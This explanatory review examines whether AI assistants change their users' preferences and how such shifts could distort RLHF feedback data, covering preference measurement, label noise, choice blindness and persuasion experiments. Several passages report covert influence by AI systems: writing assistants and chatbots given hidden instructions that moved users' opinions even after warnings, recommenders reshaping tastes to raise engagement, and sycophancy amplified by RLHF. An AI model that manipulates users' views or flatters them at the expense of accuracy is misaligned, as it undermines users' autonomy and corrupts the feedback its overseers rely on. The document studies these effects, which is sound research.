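# Whether AI assistants change their users' preferences: measuring the shifts and their effect on feedback data

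## What it means for an assistant to change its users' preferences

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. People consult assistants about code, essays, medical symptoms and relationships, and doing so may change what some of them want. Suppose a woman has always taken her personal troubles to a close friend. After chatting with an assistant every day for a month, she would rather tell the assistant when something goes wrong at home. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reported a shift of this kind among people who talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days.

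Such a shift matters to the woman and her friend. It may also matter to people she will never meet, because companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. If assistants change raters' preferences, they also change the standard developers use to train the next assistant. Whether this happens is an empirical question with several parts, and it is easy to assume that answering one part answers the others.

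### Preferences, beliefs and habits

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The woman, for example, now ranks the assistant above the friend for a certain sort of trouble. Other things about her may have changed as well. She may have a new belief about what is true, such as that the assistant will not judge her. She may have a new attitude, a leaning for or against something considered on its own, and like chatbots more than she did. Her values, the things that matter to her in general, such as loyalty or privacy, may have changed, though a month is a short time for that. Or she may have formed a habit, and open the app at ten in the evening because she usually does.

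A user's attitudes, preferences, choices, beliefs and values don't always change together. She could warm to chatbots and still rank her friend higher. She could open the app from habit and wish, halfway through, that she had phoned someone instead. A new belief can also reverse her preference without changing her values, as when she has always wanted a patient listener and finds out that the assistant is one. Shi and colleagues measured belief and choice separately in a set of shorter experiments. They asked participants how supportive and how judgmental a conversation partner was, and then whom they would choose next time.

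Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a theoretical paper on what an AI system should aim at when people change, are inclined not to count a preference as changed if it shifted only because a belief did. They treat appetite the same way, so someone who turns down breakfast after eating breakfast has not changed in any interesting sense. But they concede that existing methods for inferring what people want cannot reliably separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases, so they group all of these under the term "cognitive state". The distinction still matters for judging whether a change harmed the user, because if the shift came from a false belief, correcting that belief might undo it. A thumbs-up rating does not show which part of the user's cognitive state changed.

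Preferences can be measured by what people say they prefer (stated preferences) or by what they choose (revealed preferences). The month-long ChatGPT trial measured stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether people's answers match where they actually go for support. Their survey also asked about the AI and the human separately, so a participant could say yes to both. An increase in people saying yes to the AI therefore does not by itself show that anyone prefers it to a friend.

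Behaviour is no clearer as evidence of what people prefer. The woman may turn to the assistant at three in the morning because her friend is asleep, in which case her choice reflects who is available rather than whom she would rather talk to. Shi and colleagues emphasise that people often get emotional support from a source they would not have picked, because the one they wanted was unavailable.

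### Drift, induced shift and welcome persuasion

People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A woman's preferences may change because a friend had a baby and stopped answering messages, or because she read a great deal about AI that month. Preference drift is any change in a person's or a population's preferences over time, whatever the cause. An induced shift is the part of that change that would not have happened without the AI system. Comparing the same people before and after they use an assistant cannot isolate the induced shift.

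Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) under which the AI system always does nothing. They call the course a person's evaluations would take under that policy the natural evolution. A system influences the person if the probabilities of the possible courses differ from the natural ones. Researchers can't observe the same woman over the same month both with and without the assistant, so they estimate an induced shift by comparing groups, ideally ones formed by random assignment. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define, as Carroll and colleagues admit. Without this assistant, the woman might have used another company's, used a search engine, or kept her troubles to herself, and each alternative gives a different measure of how much the assistant changed her.

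The broader term user-shaping covers any influence of an assistant on its users' preferences, beliefs or values, whether or not anybody intended it. None of these terms implies harm. A tutor that leaves a pupil fond of algebra has induced a shift, and so has an effective therapy chatbot. It would be useful to distinguish persuasion that the person would endorse, but two examples from Carroll and colleagues make this distinction difficult. Bob does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories. It shows him some anyway, and he comes to believe them, wants more and approves of having seen them. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nag her. It nags her anyway, she exercises, and she now approves of the nagging, including on future evenings when she will not want it.

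Most people would object to what happened to Bob and forgive what happened to Diana, yet the two cases are mathematically identical, with the same possible states, actions and payoffs before and after. If we judge by what people want afterwards, the conspiracy feed is acceptable, and if we judge by what they wanted beforehand, the trainer is not. So a record of preferences cannot show which influence was welcome. We also need to know other things, such as whether the system told the truth and whether the person would accept the change if she knew how it had come about. The woman might stand by her change if she had simply discovered a good listener, but she might not if she learned that the assistant had won her over by agreeing with everything she said. A trial that measures the size of the shift does not show whether the influence was welcome.

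### How an assistant learns from ratings

After its initial training on large quantities of text, a language model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer a question. Developers close much of the gap with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the basic recipe in three steps:

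1. Train a language model that can follow users' questions.
2. Collect people's preferences between answers, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer.
3. Adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

The approach predates chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds each, and said which clip showed the better behaviour. Five hours of judgments or less were enough to teach most of the tasks, even though the system never saw the score that normally defines success. With assistants, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

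To get from choices to scores, the usual tool is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a number r, its reward. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. If a's reward is higher by 1, the formula gives about 73%; if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

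In training, the developers use the formula to infer the rewards from the raters' choices. They adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Reducing these penalties over many thousands of comparisons moves the scores towards the raters' verdicts. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

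The reward r(a) depends only on the answer and the prompt, not on who is judging or when. The original paper makes this assumption explicit in its quantitative test, which supposes that one reward function generates the person's preferences. Christiano and colleagues expected their *estimate* of that function to change as comparisons came in, and chose training algorithms that could handle this, but they treated the function itself as fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise describes the learned function as a surrogate for the true reward function, and points out a tacit assumption that the two would lead to the same best behaviour.

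Lambert writes that "human preferences constantly drift throughout their experiences". A rater's preferences can drift within a single labelling session, as they judge many examples in a row. This is a problem because training treats each judgment as independent of the last.

In a hypothetical example, raters split evenly in January between a warm answer and a brisk one, so the fitted gap in reward is zero. By June, 65 in 100 choose the warm answer, which implies a gap of about 0.62. Pooling the two batches in equal numbers gives a gap of about 0.30, which is wrong for both months. The formula assumes a fixed gap, so it treats the disagreement as noise even though the raters' preferences changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. These remedies are sensible for a rater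 who has grown careless, but less clearly suited to one whose preferences have changed.

### From recommender systems to chatbots

The worry that a system might change its users' preferences predates ChatGPT and developed around recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites warnings that go back to 2017. The concern is that a recommender built to maximise long-run engagement can raise its score either by finding what people like or by changing what they like, even if no designer intended the change. It might move people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content exists for them or because strong tastes bring in more clicks than mild ones.

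In that paper's simulation, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning for long-term engagement made users' tastes converge on a single point. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. With a recommender that chose at random, used to represent having no recommender, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. However, the users were also simulated, and their tastes changed according to rules the researchers took from earlier work. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

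In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended the argument to chatbots and RLHF, using a formal model called the Dynamic Reward MDP, in which a person's reward function can change. Chatbots have more opportunity to change preferences than recommenders do, because a recommender only selects from what other people have made, while an assistant writes its own replies to one person, who may be telling it about her marriage.

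### The loop and its four links

The process forms a loop: a model talks to users, the users change, they supply feedback data (ratings, comparisons, thumbs up or down, and signals from ordinary use), and developers train the next model on that data.

Developers already have many of the tools they need to collect feedback from users. Lambert describes products that show users two answers and ask which is better, or put thumbs under each reply. *DRIFT* (2025) uses the dissatisfaction that users show in real conversations as a training signal, on the grounds that it is abundant and hand-made comparisons are expensive. Developers also have good reason to keep collecting new feedback. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a dataset collected in advance, from online RLHF, which collects more comparisons during training.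 Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training improved performance and kept their system from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. Lambert also says the best comparisons involve answers from the current family of models. Developers therefore keep collecting feedback from people who may have been talking to the previous model in the meantime.

That the loop could run does not show that it does. Four things would have to be true, and each needs its own evidence:

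1. **The assistant changes people.** Some preference of theirs differs from what it would have been without the assistant.
2. **The change lasts.** It is still there when they next give feedback, which may be weeks after the conversation that caused it.
3. **The change alters their ratings.** Faced with the same two answers, they now choose differently, or choose the same one more often.
4. **The altered ratings alter the model.** The difference survives the pooling of data and the fitting of the reward model, and shows up in how the next assistant behaves.

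An assistant can change a user's preferences without affecting the reward model. Suppose the assistant permanently led the woman with the friend to prefer an assistant to a person. A comparison screen doesn't record that preference directly, because both answers come from an assistant. Her change reaches the reward model only if it has also changed which answers she prefers, for instance if she now marks down a reply that suggests she call her friend. That may have happened, but a survey about whom she would rather talk to cannot establish it. The company also may not train on her comparisons. Lambert notes that, depending on the application, companies either train on users' comparisons or only use them to evaluate their models.

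Evidence that altered ratings change a model does not show that an assistant altered the raters' preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines the tendency of assistants to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It sets out conditions under which preference data tilts the reward and then changes the model's behaviour. This result would hold even if the raters had always liked flattery. And even if assistants do change preferences and the resulting ratings do change later models, the size of the effect would remain open. A small shift could fade over each cycle of training and use, or grow from one release to the next if each new model pushed people further in the same direction.

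All four links, like RLHF itself, depend on the person having a preference to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often give answers without having a settled opinion, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, disputes that ratings reflect stable internal states at all. If they are right about a given question, a different answer next month may not reflect any change in the person.

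## Checking that there is a stable preference to measure

A researcher asks the woman with the close friend, in March and again in April, whom she would rather tell when something goes wrong at home. She chooses her friend in March and the assistant in April. The assistant may have changed what she wants. But she may also have had no view and picked an answer each time to be obliging, or made up her mind on the spot in April with a recent quarrel in mind. She may have read "rather tell" as "trust more" the first time and "find easier to tell" the second, or it may have been late and she ticked the wrong box. The researcher would see the same two answers in every case, and all of these explanations except the first also apply to people who have never used an assistant.

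### Missing opinions and improvised ones

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's survey answers correlated only weakly with their own later answers. Many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues, who recount this research, call such answers by their usual name, non-attitudes. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the spread of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Well-informed people also give non-attitudes on questions they have not considered before. For many people, what they want from a machine companion is probably such a question.

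The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of options in mind, and construct one when asked from whatever considerations seem relevant. The evidence goes back to gambling experiments he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, in which people chose one bet over another and then set a higher price on the one they had turned down. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved than when they are described as lives lost. The same person might therefore rank answers differently when scoring them from 0 to 100 than when comparing them in pairs.

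Constructed preferences can still be useful. If a rater picks answer A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defend training on it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, and they place answers on a spectrum. Non-attitudes contain no information about what a person values, constructed preferences contain some, and genuine preferences hold up over time and across wordings and predict what the person does. They add a further category, measurement artefacts, for answers that come from a confusing task or a careless reading. They would discard non-attitudes, interpret constructed preferences with caution, repair the tasks that produce artefacts, and train on genuine preferences. A statistical model that treats all four as one kind of noise would not capture these differences.

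Differing readings of a question are harder to catch. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may apply her own reading consistently, so asking them again will not expose the difference. Finding it requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how groups respond to the same item. An assistant could also change how a user reads the question. After a month of sympathetic replies, a user might mean something new by "helpful" and rate answers differently, even though what she wants from either kind of help has not changed.

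### Do people agree with themselves?

A single answer cannot show where on the spectrum it belongs. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating the item later, rewording it, reordering its options, and asking different items that bear on the same value.

The researchers tried the first check on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored the replies of AI models. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the researchers looked only at cases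 that were already inconsistent. They also sorted the cases by judgment, partly by asking whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about such content, which helps explain why they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude.

For the check on wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They judged that the prompts in three pairs made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

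On a pair of questions about reverse-engineering software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out in the means, which were 48.2 for one wording and 49.3 for the other. On the reactor pair, the differences did not cancel out, and the means were 79.6 and 64.7. A researcher who used one wording before a trial and the other afterwards would have recorded a 15-point shift in the group's opinion. However, there were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided that the wordings in each were equivalent.

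### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. No annotator in the PluriHarms dataset rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers inferred consistency from ratings of different prompts. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided that by the variation they would expect if the person's ratings were grouped at random. A lower ratio means more consistent ratings, and people below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people above it.

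The paper's appendix doesn't support the 18.6%. In it, the researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people per prompt and taking the majority verdict. Panels drawn from the more consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from everybody on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7.3%). These counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the reported figure, but the sum doesn't measure the effect of removing either half. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so about 11% is the safer figure.

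The ratio also may not measure consistency. A rater who thinks everything to do with self-harm is dangerous will vary little within that theme and look consistent, while one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions will look inconsistent, though she may be the more careful judge. Li and colleagues had focused on borderline prompts, where a small change in the panel of raters can change the verdict. They also regard disagreement over such prompts as information about people's values and experience. For instance, people who had met more toxicity online tended to give higher harm ratings. So the result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the lenient ones lacked opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering them out would improve a reward model.

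### How much answers move without an assistant

A cleaner test is to repeat identical questions on purpose. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the details and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Out of 1,410 recruits, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had used a similar design with groups of 30 and 82.

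On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when nearly every consideration favoured one patient and least consistent when the considerations conflicted. No AI system tried to influence anyone between sessions, so these figures give a rough idea of how much answers change without that influence. The figures come from the minority of participants who kept returning, all laypeople making hypothetical choices, so they may not apply to opinions about chatbots.

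Some of the movement was systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a small statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models' predictions matched, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been tiring and taking short cuts, or they might have worked out what they thought mattered. A developer would want to ignore the first kind of change and respect the second, but the researchers conclude that one cannot tell from the choices alone which occurred.

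### Choice blindness

People who know their own preferences well should notice when someone attributes the wrong one to them. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made, an effect called choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the altered answers, but some still defended the opposite of what they had said.

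Wu applied the method to the task that raters do for RLHF. Fifty people recruited through the online platform Prolific each read 20 pairs of AI answers and selected the better answer in each pair. On four trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their selection, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four swaps.

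Their written justifications make the result less stark. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the reasons fitted the answer the person had originally picked, even though the substituted answer was on the screen. In 42 cases (21%), the person praised features of the substituted answer, and in 71 the comments were too vague to assign to either. Wu used language models to sort the justifications and then checked the results by hand.

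The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because participants had already chosen when the swap took place and an ordinary rating system would have stored their real choice. They also never judged the same pairs a second time, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have reversed themselves. Wu lists such retests as future work. Only an explicit objection counted as detection, so some participants may have noticed something odd, blamed a faulty website and carried on without being counted. In the questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected described the manipulation.

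Choice blindness still matters for surveys taken before and after people use an assistant, because a false report can turn into a real preference. Wu cites experiments in which people later favoured the face they wrongly believed they had chosen, and in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If people come to want what they think they said they wanted, a survey question about AI companionship may help form an opinion they did not have before they were asked.

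### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how much unreliable labelling a reward model can tolerate. Wu reversed a random share of the labels on the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, then trained reward models on the result and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. This experiment did not involve the 50 participants, and the reversals did not imitate any particular kind of human error.

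The reward signal was measured as the average gap in reward between the chosen answer and the rejected one. For a model with 86 million parameters, it halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and for a model with 2 billion, it halved when 32.6% were wrong. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of quality, is the share of test comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. It barely changed, falling for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

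The Bradley–Terry formula shows how both can be true. If 90 in 100 raters prefer answer a to answer b, the reward gap is about 2.20. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, 74 in 100 appear to prefer a (72 of the original 90, plus 2 of the other 10), and the gap falls by more than half, to about 1.05. But a still ranks above b, and pairwise accuracy only measures which answer ranks higher, so a developer who watches accuracy alone could overlook a lot of bad data.

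It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest reward gaps, the signal nearly vanished, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The first result is a concern because the kidney study found that people are least consistent on close calls. But Wu reversed every one of those close calls, while an unsure rater, who chooses more or less at random, would get only about half of them wrong.

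To test how label errors might affect a model's behaviour, Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained with half the labels reversed picked answers that were no better than random ones, according to the reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Wu did not train a language model by reinforcement learning, and companies use much larger reward models, which may tolerate more label errors or make them harder to detect.

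Replacing people with AI judges does not obviously help. Wu told fifteen language models, some of them now two years old, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine corrected the error almost every time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. When Wu instead stated their choice correctly and pressed them to reconsider, they gave way at a median rate of 91%.

### Fatigue and distress

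Random errors tend to cancel out over many raters, but errors that share a cause may not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters who work for long periods under stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Raters at one contractor often share a schedule and material, so their preferences might shift together.

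If a fraction f of the ratings come from people in such a state, and the state raises their chance of preferring the comforting answer by δ, the overall share preferring it rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap goes from zero to about 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not remove the shift, and it may not make the estimate much more precise. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

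All of these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and present no data showing that the effect exists. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers screen violent and abusive material, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers. The most direct test would check whether raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only the companies and their contractors hold the necessary records. For now, the idea is a reason to log working hours and recent material alongside each rating. Without that log, a developer who saw raters increasingly prefer sympathetic answers could easily attribute the change to the assistant when the job had caused it.

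### How misreporting imitates change

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people, twice, whether they would want an AI to comfort them after a bad day. 200 of them actually would and 800 would not, and nobody changes their mind between the surveys. But each person has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer each time, which is plausible given the 6% to 20% that Keswani and colleagues found.

A person appears to switch if she misreports in exactly one of the two surveys. The chance of this is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so 180 people seem to have changed their preference even though none has. Now suppose 100 of the 800 do come to want the comfort, so the true share rises from 20% to 30%.

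| Out of 1,000 people | No real change | True rise from 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes in the first survey | 260 | 260 |
| Say yes in the second survey | 260 | 340 |
| Appear to switch from no to yes | 90 | 162 |
| Appear to switch from yes to no | 90 | 82 |
| Appear to switch in either direction | 180 | 244 |

The survey shows a rise from 26% to 34%. If the true share is p and the error rate is e, the survey records e + (1 − 2e)p, so with 10% errors every measured change is 80% of the true change. The reward gap shrank in the same way when Wu reversed labels at random.

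Counting the people who switched is a poor way to look for the effect, since most of the 244 would have appeared to switch anyway. Following only those who said no at first is worse. Even when no one's preference changes, 90 of those 740 people say yes the second time, and a careless report could claim that the assistant had persuaded 12% of them. The net change is more reliable. It is zero in the first scenario and eight points in the second, which understates the true change of ten points but gets the direction right.

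### Setting a baseline

The first precaution is to ask the question at least twice before anyone uses the assistant. If 18% of answers differ between the two rounds, and nobody has changed their mind, the formula gives an error rate of 10%. The two rounds should be about as far apart as the measurements in the trial, because agreement over an afternoon is weak evidence of agreement over a month. For rating work, Ghafouri and colleagues advise repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend letting people say they are unsure.

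Several questions about the same preference are better than one. If three yes/no questions each have a 10% error rate and the errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong only 2.8% of the time. False switching, where a person's answer changes between surveys but their preference doesn't, drops from 18% to about 5%, and a true rise of ten points is measured as 9.4 points. The gain is smaller if people misread all three questions in the same way, so the questions should be worded differently from each other. Each question should keep the same wording from one survey to the next.

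The researchers then need a control group, chosen at random, that answers the same questions on the same dates without using the assistant. If yes answers rise by eight percentage points among users and by three in the control group, the estimated induced shift is five points. This subtraction removes the effects of news events, survey fatigue and opinions that the first survey helped to form, provided that they affect both groups equally. It fails if the assistant changes how accurately people report their preferences. For example, using the assistant might help people work out what they think, reducing their error rate from 10% to 5%. If the true share of yes answers stays at 20%, the recorded share among users drops from 26% to 23%, so the assistant seems to have made people less favorable when their preferences haven't changed. Repeating some questions within the final survey, in both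 groups, would show whether the error rates differ.

Researchers who drop inconsistent participants before comparing the groups should choose whom to drop using answers from before the trial and apply the same rule to everyone, because inconsistency during the trial may be an effect of the assistant. They should also report the result with those participants included. People without a firm preference may be the easiest for an assistant to influence, so a study could find little change only because it excluded them.

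## Measuring the effect of a single interaction

The quickest way to test whether an assistant changes people is to study a single interaction. For example, a researcher might ask people to discuss fracking with a chatbot for ten minutes, or to write a short essay while a program suggests how to continue their sentences, and then test whether their views on fracking differ from what they would otherwise have been. Such experiments are fairly cheap, and thousands of people have taken part in them. Most measure attitudes, beliefs or moral judgements on a scale, but a few measure choices, such as how to divide a budget or how much to give to charity. These experiments can show whether an assistant changes people and how long the change lasts, but they reveal little about what people want from assistants.

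### How the experiments work

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Ask people for their view on an issue. Some researchers skip this step, or do it weeks earlier.
2. Assign each person at random to the assistant under test or to a control group.
3. Let them write or talk, usually for between five and fifteen minutes.
4. Ask for their view afterwards, ideally among questions about other things.
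5. Invite them back weeks or months later and ask again.

Random assignment ensures that the groups differ only by chance at the start, but how to interpret a later difference depends on what the control group did. If the control group worked without AI, the difference includes every effect of the assistant, from the opinions it expressed to the typing it saved. A control group that chats with an AI about an unrelated subject is a closer match, though the treatment group still spends longer thinking about the issue. A control group that discusses the same issue with a neutral AI isolates the effect of the treatment AI's slant, but the comparison doesn't measure any influence the neutral AI has. Some researchers also have a group read the AI's arguments as plain text, to test whether the interaction has an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

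Asking for people's views beforehand makes the estimate more precise, because views differ between people far more than one conversation is likely to change them. If answers before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − r². If r is 0.8, the factor is 0.36, so 360 participants give as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without a baseline. But people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. Being asked the same question twice within 15 minutes also gives them a strong hint about the study's purpose.

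Hints about a study's purpose can produce demand effects, which are changes in answers that arise because participants guess what the experimenter expects. Random assignment does not remove these effects. Someone whose chatbot spent ten minutes arguing for fracking can guess the hypothesis far more easily than someone who chatted about her dog, so only the treated group has much opportunity to adjust its answers to fit. Researchers try to limit the problem by adding distractor questions, collecting baseline answers weeks in advance, or measuring choices that cost participants money. They can also ask participants what they thought the study was about.

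### Writing assistants that take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others saw suggested text whenever they paused, written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. A hidden instruction made the suggestions argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad.

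People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media was good, and people with the critical one were twice as likely to argue that it was bad. The assistants had less effect on opinions in a later survey, where 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The size of this effect, the difference in average answers divided by their standard deviation, was 0.22, which places the average person with the favourable assistant at about the 59th percentile of the control group. The critical assistant had an effect of 0.19 in the other direction. The effect on the writing was about 0.5, so a post written with an assistant is a poor guide to how far its author's opinion has changed.

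Jakesch and colleagues wanted to avoid commitment effects, so they waited until the end to ask people what they had believed before the task. The assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Asking users to recall how their views changed would therefore miss part of the change.

Demand effects probably do not explain the result. The survey question did not come immediately after the writing task, and only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. Most also did not notice the slant, so they are unlikely to have copied it to please the experimenters. Among participants whose assistant agreed with them, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them.

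Several of the same researchers tested newer models in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). A news report, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), gives the details. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. The attitudes of those who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group's, on a five-point scale.

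Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a smaller effect than the suggestions did, which indicates that the arguments were not the whole cause. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggested words, and Scientific American reports a shift among people who did not use the suggestions. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the full control group could be misleading. But in the 2023 experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant disagreed with them. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing would have included a larger share of opponents of the AI's position, which would make their shift towards it harder to dismiss.

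The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers collected baseline opinions weeks before the writing task, which reduced the pressure to be consistent and made the study's purpose less obvious. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The treatment group's opinions moved from the baseline towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not.

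Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it immediately afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was surprised the advance warning failed, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation, and suggested that people may need to see warnings alongside the biased suggestions. The result is also a problem for researchers, who commonly rely on telling participants the truth afterwards to undo the effects of a deception.

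It is less clear why writing with the assistant changed people's minds. Persuasion by argument would probably build up over the course of a post, but in the 2023 experiment the groups already differed in their first sentences. People might instead infer their opinions from what they see themselves write, much as participants in the choice-blindness experiments came to favour options they wrongly believed they had chosen, or they might adjust their opinions to avoid contradicting their own text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another possibility, that people who write with inline suggestions stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on the AI's. If so, they could reject every suggestion and still spend the whole task thinking about the topics the AI raised.

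### Chatbots with a political slant

Unlike autocomplete, a chatbot lets people ask questions and push back. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each person a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. Participants had to send at least three messages and sent about five on average.

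In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot added 5.0 points to education and 3.4 to welfare, and cut 6.6 from public safety and 1.8 from veterans.

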